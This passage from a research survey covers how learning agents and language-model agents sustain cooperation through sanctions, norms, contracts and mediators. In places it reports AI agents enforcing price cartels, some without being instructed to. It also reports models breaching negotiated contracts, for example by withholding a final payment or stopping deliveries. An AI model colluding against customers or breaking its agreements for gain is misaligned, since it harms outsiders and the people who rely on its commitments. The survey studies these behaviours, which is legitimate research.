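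Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, further berries become worth only 1 point to it. An agent can fire a punishing beam that costs it 20 points and its target 35. The experiment had three conditions:

1. **No rules.** Punishing always loses points.
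2. **A useful rule.** An agent that eats a poisonous berry changes colour in the view of the others. Whoever then hits it receives the 35 points it loses, for a profit of 15.
3. **A useful and a pointless rule.** Eating one kind of harmless berry has the same consequences as eating the poisonous kind.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because too much else happened before it took effect. With the useful rule, they learned to avoid it and eventually earned more as a group, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

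Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the groups with the pointless rule earned the most in the fourth, fifth and sixth. Their lead in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The agents learned to punish before they learned to obey, and the pointless rule gave them more violations to practise on. They therefore punished more reliably, which taught them to avoid the poison sooner.

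Comparisons within each condition partly support this explanation. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less of the next fifth poisoned (a correlation of −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues also placed trained agents one at a time in an empty room with a berry or a rule-breaker. Agents trained with both rules were quicker to punish the rule-breaker and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry.

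The agents learned to enforce rules, but they did not face a social dilemma. Berries were plentiful, so the agents did not compete for them, and the poison harmed the agent that ate it. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and a large reward for enforcing them, so the experiment does not explain why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off.

### Norms that groups settle on by themselves

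In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn the rules from one another's behaviour. Each agent sees every sanction in its group, as well as every case in which an agent could have punished another but did not. It trains a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent gets an extra reward for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

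This solves the second-order problem by changing the agents. Somebody has to build into each agent the desire to punish with the majority, just as Hughes and colleagues built in guilt.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with the same learners without the extra reward, in two games:

- **Planting berries.** Berries come in red, green and blue, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of all the plants. The group therefore gains by agreeing on one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red and the other half from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating.
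- **Cleaning a river.** The game is like Cleanup, but with two kinds of pollution. Apples do not grow if the agents remove both kinds equally, so they have to agree on which kind to remove.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey when it eats, so free-riders are easy to spot. Agents can fire a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10.

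The groups with classifiers earned more in both games, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They fired at least as often as the other groups, and more often in the river game, so the improvement must have come from their choice of whom to punish. In the berry game, agents that free-rode or planted a less common colour became more likely to be hit than those that planted the dominant colour.

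The classifiers had to stop learning partway through training. In the river game, group reward rose early and then declined when they kept learning, possibly because once nobody breaks a rule, the network gets no more examples of violations and loses its ability to recognize them. Yang and colleagues' harvesting agent had a similar problem when it stopped distinguishing successful cleaning from misses. Agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those that saw every sanction.

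Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, although it is no agent's favourite colour. The agents had happened to plant a lot of blue early on and began to punish those that did something else. This kept an inferior norm in place, because any agent that tried to replace it was likely to be punished.

A norm can also benefit those who enforce it and harm everyone else. If firms punish a competitor for cutting its price, customers pay more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found that simple reinforcement learners in a simulated market answered a price cut with a larger one a period later, leaving the agent that cut first worse off. Agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, did much the same when the researchers told them to hold the monopoly price and punish cuts.

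Some agents learned this without such an instruction. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also reports training a language-model agent solely to exploit a cheating competitor, then having it play against a copy of itself. The copies enforced a cartel in four of nine runs, two of them narrowly, and ended up in a price war in two others.

High prices may not depend on punishment, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) paired trained pricing agents with a scripted opponent that charges a high price until the other undercuts it, then charges a low price forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 77 per cent undercut this opponent within four periods and never returned to cooperation. Agents may therefore respond to price cuts with their own cuts, yet not be deterred by the threat of the same response from an opponent. A regulator would have to test how agents react to punishment to find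 out whether it sustains a cartel, because prices alone would not show this.

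## Binding contracts between reinforcement learners

Gifts fade because the recipient keeps them whatever it does, and punishment fails when nobody wants to bear its cost. A contract signed before play avoids both problems as long as something enforces it. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen and colleagues add a short negotiation to the start of a Markov game:

1. One agent, the proposer, names a contract.
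2. Every other agent accepts or vetoes it. A single veto means that they play the original game.
3. If everyone accepts, they play with changed rewards.

When the agents take the joint action a in state s, agent i receives

rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

where rᵢ is its reward in the original game and θᵢ is the transfer it receives under the contract, which is negative if it has to pay. The transfers always sum to zero.

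We can predict what selfish agents will do by working backwards from the last decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 under the contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, but −2 if the second player vetoes it. The second player therefore accepts the contract, so the first has reason to propose it.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare if the game is fully observable and the set of possible contracts is rich enough. Geffner and colleagues' theorem about pledges is weaker in one respect, because it establishes that a good equilibrium exists but does not rule out bad ones.

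The conditions are demanding. The contract must depend on the state of the world and on every agent's actions, and it must allow transfers large enough to outweigh any gain from misbehaving. The agents must also know one another's payoffs and be unable to leave a contract after signing it.

The idea of the proof is as follows. Let W be the highest welfare the game can yield, and let Vⱼ be what agent j expects to get after a veto. The proposer can write a contract that makes any agent pay a large sum to the others whenever it departs from a welfare-maximising policy. It can then add fixed payments that leave each of the other agents with Vⱼ + ε, where ε is a small positive number. These agents all gain by accepting. With n agents in total, the proposer gets

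W − Σⱼ Vⱼ − (n − 1)ε

where the sum covers everyone except the proposer. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no equilibrium gives the proposer less than W − Σⱼ Vⱼ. No other agent gets less than Vⱼ, because it can veto. These minimum payoffs already add up to W, so the agents must reach W, and each must get exactly its minimum.

This argument is complete for two agents. If several agents vote simultaneously, it also requires that no agent vetoes a contract it likes just because it expects another agent to veto it.

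### Who keeps the gain

The same argument shows that the proposer takes the entire gain from cooperation. The contract with a fine of 1.5 splits the gain evenly only because it treats the two players alike. If the row player could propose any contract, it would keep the fine and add a fee of 1, which the column player pays whatever happens:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
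| **Row defects** | −0.5, −2.5 | −1, −3 |

Cooperating is still better by 0.5 for each player. The row player now gets 0 and the column player gets −2, the same as if it vetoed the contract. With a fee of 0.99, the column player would be slightly better off signing. Total welfare is as high as under the even split, and the theorem concerns only the total, so it gives no reason to prefer either contract. An agent's payoff depends on who may propose contracts and on how well the agent would do without one.

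Letting a second agent propose contracts is a risky remedy, because the outcome can then be inefficient, as Christoffersen and colleagues show with an example. A lone proposer wants to maximize welfare because it keeps everything above the others' veto payoffs, but when two agents compete to propose, neither can count on keeping that surplus.

A lone proposer also misses worthwhile deals if it does not know the others' payoffs. Suppose the job's value v to the payer and its cost c to the worker are both uniform on 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own number. If the payer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a worker accepts a price p with probability p, so the payer maximises its expected gain, (v − p) × p, by offering v/2. The worker then refuses half of the worthwhile jobs, and the average combined gain is 1/8 instead of the attainable 1/6.

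*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, also shows that when agents see only part of the state and choose from a limited set of contracts, richer sets lead to higher welfare. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, by contrast, a wider choice of promises could lower welfare, because a player could impose a promise on someone who would have refused it, which the veto prevents. For Haupt and colleagues, the remaining problem is exploration, because learners have to find the better contract that a larger set may contain.

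### Learning to play before learning to sign

Exploration is difficult because the value of a contract depends on how the agents will behave under it. New learners act almost at random and ignore fines, so signing brings them no benefit and may lower their reward. If they learn to veto every contract early on, they never get the practice that would make a contract worth signing.

Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), separates the two tasks:

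- **Playing.** The training program draws contracts at random and puts them into force without asking the agents. Each agent learns how to act under any contract it may face.
- **Negotiating.** The program freezes what the agents have learned about playing. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept, given how everyone will behave afterwards.

The method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one learner prepares for many possible weightings of several goals. Freezing each agent's behaviour under every contract before negotiation also removes a bargaining tactic. Agents that kept learning might learn to get better terms by performing badly under contracts that favour the proposer.

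The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five domains: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup, and a traffic simulation in which cars can delay an ambulance at a merge. In most of these settings, agents with contracts achieved higher welfare than selfish learners without them.

Contracts did not help in two cases, Harvest with two agents, which was hardly a dilemma to begin with, and the public goods game. In theory, the incentives in a public goods game are easy to fix. In the four-player example in which a token in the pool returns 0.4 to its contributor, a player that had to pay the others 0.7 for each token it kept would contribute everything. The failure in the public goods game was therefore probably due to the learning or the range of contracts on offer.

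The experiments tested much simpler contracts than the theorem allows. Each contract was a single number whose meaning the researchers had chosen by hand. In Cleanup, the number set the payment for each piece of waste an agent removed, and in Harvest, it set the fine for taking an apple where few were left. The agents only had to agree on the amount. The researchers had already used their understanding of the game to decide which behaviour to reward or fine, which is often the hardest part of writing a contract.

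The agents also could not breach a contract, so the results show that learners can agree on useful incentives when enforcement is perfect and free. The results provide no evidence about agents that can hide what they did or refuse to pay.

### Contracts to take an action

A contract can also specify what an agent will do instead of what it will pay. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had already tested this kind of contract in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), using a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied players share it.

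If everyone always discards, the game ends in a three-way draw worth 1/3 each, and this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Two players that exchange chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each. But each would gain by accepting a chip and giving none back, so the two face a social dilemma. Such conflicts seem to be common. Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 three-player games with two actions per player, and in 54 per cent of them one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy.

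Ordinary learners in Gifting soon stopped giving. One learned to give when its partner was a program that copied its moves, so the learners could respond to reciprocity but did not start reciprocating on their own.

The researchers then let every player submit an offer at each step. An offer names a partner, an action for that partner, and an action that the player promises in return. If two players submit matching offers, the simulation blocks all their other actions, so they have to do as they promised. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two reliably formed an alliance against the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and those that signed more contracts to exchange chips tended to finish with more chips.

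These contracts helped the players that signed them but did not raise total welfare, because the prize is always 1 and an alliance can gain only by taking the third player's share. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rule that every agent must consent, the excluded player would have vetoed them. Pigou's objection that the parties to a contract may ignore those outside it also applies to artificial agents.

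#### When agents can break their word

In another version, the agents could break their contracts. An agent that didn't take the promised action within six steps lost 1, as much as the whole prize.

This made it harder for agents to learn to sign contracts. An agent can avoid the penalty by keeping its promise or by never making one, and unskilled agents found the second easier. The training program therefore picked a random contract for two uncommitted agents and made each propose it with a probability of at least one half. Like the first phase of MOCA, this gives agents the experience of contracts they need before they can tell which ones are worth having.

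At first the agents signed contracts to discard their chips. Later they learned that exchanging chips was beneficial, and pairs formed alliances. They gave less than they had when they could not breach contracts, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that occasional breaches left some of the earlier greed and fear in place.

Enforcing a contract over actions requires control of an agent's software, so that its actions can be blocked, while enforcing a contract over payments requires control only of its money. Agreeing on every move is also tedious in a large world. Hughes and colleagues expect that agents there would need contracts about broader features of the situation, or a shared representative whose decisions they could defer to.

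### A principal that cannot see the agent's action

All these contracts respond to actions that the simulation can observe. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) study a principal that sees only the outcome. Holmström's team had the same difficulty with hidden effort, but here the principal is an outside party that makes the payments. These payments can never be negative, a condition economists call limited liability.

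In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an action that costs it 0.8 and one that costs nothing. The costly action leads to a good outcome 90 per cent of the time, and the free action does so 10 per cent of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal.

Suppose the principal pays b after a good outcome. The agent takes the costly action if

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

and so b must be at least 1. With a payment of 1, the principal gets 0.5 on average and the agent gets 0.1. With no payment, the principal gets 0.16 and the agent gets nothing. If the principal could see the action, it could pay exactly 0.8 for the costly one and keep 0.6. Hidden action therefore costs the principal 0.1, which goes to the agent.

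Limited liability protects the agent's share. If payments could be negative, the principal could pay 0.9 after a good outcome and charge 0.1 after a bad one. The agent would still choose the costly action, but its average gain would fall to zero.

#### Ruling out empty threats

Now suppose the same job comes up twice. The principal could announce that it will pay nothing in the second round if the first goes badly. The agent's chance to earn 0.1 in the second round would then depend on a good first outcome, so a first-round payment of 0.9 would be enough. The principal's expected total would rise from 1 to about 1.06.

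But after a bad first outcome, the principal would rather offer the payment of 1 and get 0.5 than offer nothing and get 0.16. The threat to offer nothing is therefore not credible, and subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes it. Ivanov and colleagues accept the resulting loss to the principal because they consider such an equilibrium more realistic than one that relies on a threat the principal would not want to carry out.

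Their algorithm starts from any payment rule, such as paying nothing. It finds the agent's best policy under the current payments, then the principal's best payments against that policy, and repeats until nothing changes. In a game of at most T steps, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium within T + 1 rounds.

The guarantee holds because the last step of the game has no later steps to take into account. After the first round of calculation, the agent responds correctly to any offer at that step, and the principal can set the right payment. Both can then work out the step before it from the correct result of the last step, and so on back to the start. In games with hidden actions and no fixed end, the procedure may never converge.

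#### Contracts learned from experience

When nobody knows the rules of the environment in advance, both calculations become learning problems. The agent uses a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each action, excluding the payment for that action, and then adds the expected payment. The principal learns which action it wants from the agent, then solves a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, to find the cheapest payments that make that action the agent's best choice.

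A small error in the payment can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. In the example with the costly action, a payment of 0.99 is just too low, so the agent switches to the free action. The principal's average payoff then falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, because a good outcome occurs only 10 per cent of the time and the principal still pays 0.99 when it does.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore consider "nudging" the agent with small extra payments to keep it on the safe side of such thresholds. Even without nudging, the learned payments brought the principal within 1 to 2 per cent of its best possible result in randomly generated, tree-structured games.

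They also tested two agents at once in a version of the Coin Game. The agents move around a 7 by 7 grid for 50 steps, and each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other's colour. Welfare is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal recommends an action to each agent and pays according to what both do, so actions are no longer hidden in this experiment. It aims to set payments that make following its recommendation each agent's best choice whatever the other does, because learners do not reliably find a particular equilibrium.

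During training, the agents matched the welfare of fully cooperative ones, and the payments totalled just over 30 per cent of that welfare. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under the learned payment rule. Welfare stayed close to that level, and the agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states.

A simpler scheme that gave the agents a constant proportion of welfare did much worse with the same budget. Ivanov and colleagues describe this scheme as the core of approaches like that of Christoffersen and colleagues. But the contracts in Cleanup and Harvest target particular actions, so the comparison shows the value of targeted payments more than an advantage over those contracts.

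The principal's payments are an outside subsidy, and limited liability prevents the principal from charging the agents to recover the cost. It also has little reason to limit the payments, since its objective weights the agents' welfare ten times as heavily as the money it pays out. During training, it needs access to the agents' estimates of how valuable their actions are, which independent firms might not want to share with whoever sets their pay.

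### What a contract cannot describe

Even a perfectly enforced contract can fail if its terms do not distinguish situations that call for different behaviour. Suppose the terms can depend on how many hours an agent works but not on whether the river or the orchard needs attention. The same rule then applies in both cases, although the best action differs.

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) build a theorem on this idea from the economic theory of incomplete contracts. They divide the possible states of the world into cells, and a contract can depend only on which cell the state falls in. If every available contract leaves some states in which no efficient outcome is an equilibrium, selfish agents must lose some welfare on average, even under the best contract.

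The loss follows almost immediately from that condition. The theorem establishes precisely when contracts fall short, but not how often. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can disappear when contracts can cover everything relevant, as Christoffersen and colleagues assume they can.

Their proposed remedy is to change the agents as well as the game. Each agent maximises

own payoff + λ × welfare

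where λ measures how much it cares about the total. To see how this helps, suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma have signed the contract with the fine of 1.5 and both cooperate. Each can also do its part carefully, which costs it 1 and benefits the other by 2, but the contract cannot detect care. Selfish players are careless and get −1 each, although both would get 0 if both took care. Taking care changes a player's objective by −1 + λ, so it becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 1.

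Huang and colleagues also ran simulations with language models that share a resource. Prosocial agents achieved higher collective gains than selfish ones under every type of contract and with every model tested. But the researchers warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify how cooperative their counterparts are, which they also cannot observe directly.

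## Contracts and mediators among language-model agents

Reinforcement learners must play many episodes under a contract before they can tell whether it is worth signing. A language model can read the terms and work out what they imply, and it can also write its own contracts. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues used this ability to compare contracts with three other ways of sustaining cooperation, on the same models and games.

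### Four games and four mechanisms

The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a sum from $2 to $5, and each gains by naming slightly less than the other. Cooperating means naming $5.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner who quadruples the money. At the same time, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
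- **Public goods game.** Three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute. A contributed point returns 0.5 to every player.

The experiments used six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. For most mechanisms, every combination of models played every game three times.

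With **repetition**, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. With **reputation**, players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent actions. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

A **contract** in CoopEval assigns a number of points to each action. A player who takes an action with a positive number receives that many points from the others, and a negative number means that the player pays. With **mediation**, players can hand their move to a third party. The models design the contracts and mediators themselves:

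1. Each model proposes a contract or a mediator.
2. The models vote for all the proposals they approve of. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. If it is a contract, each model decides whether to sign. A single refusal voids it.
4. They play the game. If there is a mediator, each model can delegate its move or choose for itself.

### How a mediator makes cooperation stable

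Tewolde and colleagues took the idea of a mediator from *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* by Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009). The mediator follows a rule that the players know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then becomes a third action:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
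|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and gets 1 more if the other player also delegates. If both delegate, each gets 2 and neither gains by switching. This holds only because the mediator defects on behalf of a lone delegator. If it cooperated in that case too, delegating would amount to cooperating, and defecting would again be the better choice.

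A mediator doesn't transfer any payoff, so it can work where side payments are impossible, and it avoids the costs of the sanctions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied. But it needs the power to act for the players, who must trust it to follow its rule.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) constructs a more limited kind of mediator for games with many players. Following the mediator is approximately an equilibrium, and the error vanishes as the number of players grows. The resulting play is also approximately an equilibrium of the original game, so the mediator could help drivers spread out over several roads, but it could not get players to cooperate if defecting were their dominant action.

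### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four mechanisms. If some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, then the game with contracts or a mediator has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough.

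In each proof, the players follow the better plan until someone deviates, then return to the original equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth only 7. With contracts, a large enough fine deters deviation, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' proof.

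The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and universal defection remains one under every mechanism. If the other player refuses every contract, a player loses nothing by refusing too. Against a player who defects, a player gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or defects. Christoffersen and colleagues could exclude such outcomes in two-player games because the second player responds to a proposal that has already been made, whereas the players in CoopEval sign simultaneously. Neither this theorem nor Geffner and colleagues' theorem about staged pledges shows that players will find the good equilibrium.

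### Which mechanisms worked

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. The averages below are theirs, and the figures for single games apply the same scale to their results:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
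| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation, simple** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, fuller** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Contracts beat mediation on average almost entirely because of the public goods game. In that game, the mediator has to defect for all the players who delegated as soon as one player stays out, because otherwise players would gain by staying out. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and a group of three is more likely than a pair to include one of them. The models signed contracts more reliably, and a signed contract can make contributing the best choice whatever the others do.

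Reputation may have failed because the models found the histories hard to interpret. Under this mechanism, they expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of decisions, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging past behaviour. He cautions that the ranking applies only to these implementations, and that other versions of reputation might do better.

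The ranking also depends on the kind of game. In the stag hunt, where mutual hunting is already an equilibrium, the average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 with the simple version of reputation. Contracts were the least effective mechanism in this game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still often failed to coordinate when they had contracts, perhaps because the contracts made a simple problem harder to understand.

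### Drafting a contract that works

A contract makes cooperation an equilibrium when the difference between what it pays cooperators and defectors offsets the gain from defecting. A difference of 0.5 is enough in the public goods game and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant 94 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma came from Qwen3-30B's contracts, which made cooperation a Nash equilibrium but not weakly dominant.

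The trust game needs a difference of 10, because the partner can gain that much by keeping the proceeds. Claude's contracts made cooperation stable 83 per cent of the time, and the other models' contracts did so 50 to 67 per cent of the time. The traveler's dilemma is difficult because a contract can make naming $5 an equilibrium without making it the best choice whatever the other player does. The contract only has to pay 1 more for $5 than for $4 to make it an equilibrium, but it has to pay 2 more than for $4 and 3 more than for $2 or $3 to make it the best choice in every case. Claude's contracts usually only made it an equilibrium.

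The group needs only one good draft, and the vote helped to select it. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often.

### Who gained from the contracts

The models did not share the gains equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Gemini with reasoning averaged 1.06, GPT-5.2 0.83, Qwen3-30B 0.78, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A score above 1 is possible because contract payments can leave one player with more than its share of the total.

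Claude's low score has an error margin of 0.29, and most of the shortfall came from the public goods game. Claude earned 0.85 points there (margin 0.62), less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. The average over all models was 1.44 (margin 0.003), so the total hardly varied between repeats, but the payments between the models varied a great deal. If the margins are standard errors over the three repeats, two results of about 1.5 and one of about −0.4 would produce Claude's figure. In the other three games, Claude averaged 0.85 on the rescaled measure, slightly more than GPT-5.2.

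Tewolde and colleagues suggest that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" to occasional defectors. That can only be part of the explanation, because a contract that rewards contributors would have compensated Claude for the others' free-riding. A single bad contract can leave a player worse off than the dilemma would have without a contract. The prompts placed no limit on the size of the payments.

### When better-scoring models spread

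The averages above give all six configurations equal weight. In practice, users might switch to whichever model earns more, and Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics. At each step, they multiplied a model's share of the population by

exp(0.1 × its average payoff against the current population)

and rescaled the shares to sum to 1. A model that earns 1 point more than another gains about 10.5 per cent on it at each step. If the difference persists for 100 steps, the ratio of their shares grows about 22,000-fold. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps.

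Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative GPT-4o became rarer. With contracts, mediation or repetition, the average rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. In the prisoner's dilemma with a good mediator, for example, a model that defects against a delegator gets 1, while two delegators get 2 each. As defectors become rarer, delegators meet one another more often, and their advantage grows.

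Models that do well at first may do poorly later. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common, but the second-lowest by the end, presumably because it had depended on partners that later disappeared.

The simulation reuses the payoffs from the original matches, so no model changes its behaviour and no new competitor enters. It shows that selection among these six configurations favours cooperation. A model trained to draft exploitative contracts could change the result, and Tewolde lists such exploitation as an open question.

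### How far the results reach

Three repeats per combination are too few to rank individual models, as Claude's result shows. The averages draw on more than 50,000 decisions and are more reliable, but their margins of error are still about 0.04 for contracts, 0.08 for mediation and 0.14 for repetition. The averages are precise enough to show that all three mechanisms greatly improve on having none, but not to rank them.

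The low baseline partly reflects the instruction to maximise points. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and found that each either cooperated far more than people usually do in a prisoner's dilemma or did not cooperate at all.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether models cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models received a score that supposedly measured their similarity to the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen3-30B cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even when told only that such a score existed but was unavailable. Tewolde reports that it made little difference whether the scores came from meaningful or arbitrary tests. This kind of cooperation has a weaker basis than cooperation under a contract that changes the payoffs.

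Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. In the story behind the traveler's dilemma, the players are two sellers who set prices, so the contracts that raised their score to 0.71 helped them keep prices high. The welfare measure leaves out their customers, who are not players.

CoopEval differs most from real agreements in enforcement. As in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, no agent can sign a contract and then refuse to pay. The games also end after one move, and every model is given all the payoffs.

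#### Contracts on a board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts in a longer game. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left.

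The players can promise to pay for each other's steps, but they can break these promises. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke 32 per cent of their promises on average. The rates ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before their first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the results were:

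| | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 steps per game, but players needed four, so they still had to trade. With a contract in ordinary language, they proposed fewer than half as many further deals, often citing the contract as a reason not to trade even though it did not cover all the steps they needed. Players can therefore do worse with a vague agreement than with none if it leads them to overestimate what they have settled.

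On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written in code raised that player's average reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theory, the proposer would have kept the whole gain. The models often agreed to cover the same number of steps for each other, even when one had much more bargaining power. When they negotiated over points instead of steps, the contracts were often very unequal. Wyse and colleagues mostly ran each model only once on each board, and the models were older or smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

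#### Contracts without enforcement

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and removed enforcement. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated 11-week contracts between a caterer and a customer, with alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices could change, and food could spoil.

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. None of the contracts had a clause covering deliveries that fell short. The models added such clauses when a prompt encouraged them to, but the clauses hardly made the contracts easier to fulfil.

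Sajja and colleagues tested whether the models would keep to a contract by giving them prepared contracts and a scripted partner that complied until the model broke the terms. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Its payoff was only about 6 per cent higher than that of a scripted customer that complied. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 per cent. The models did not become more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

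These prompts also told the models to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or said that the parties would deal with each other again, breach rates fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models usually earned less as a result, so an agent's owner gains by leaving such an instruction out.

An escrow agent like the one in Jackson and Wilkie's model could hold the customer's last payment until the food arrives. Breaches by the supplier are harder to prevent. In one case, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. Only the supplier can see its stock, its prices and what has spoiled, so an enforcer would have trouble telling a supplier that could not deliver from one that chose not to.

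## An outside planner that learns which rewards to add

A contract needs the players' consent, and players may break it later. An outside planner with its own money can change the players' payoffs without their consent. It announces what it will pay for which actions, and the players respond to the new payoffs. The planner has to work out which actions to reward and how much to offer, which is hard if it doesn't know the players' payoffs or how they learn.

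### Promises that cost nothing

Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria. An outsider now promises 3 to any player who chooses A while the other chooses B:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

A is now better by 1 whatever the other player does, so both players choose A. The outsider owes a payment only when one player chooses A and the other chooses B, so it owes nothing.

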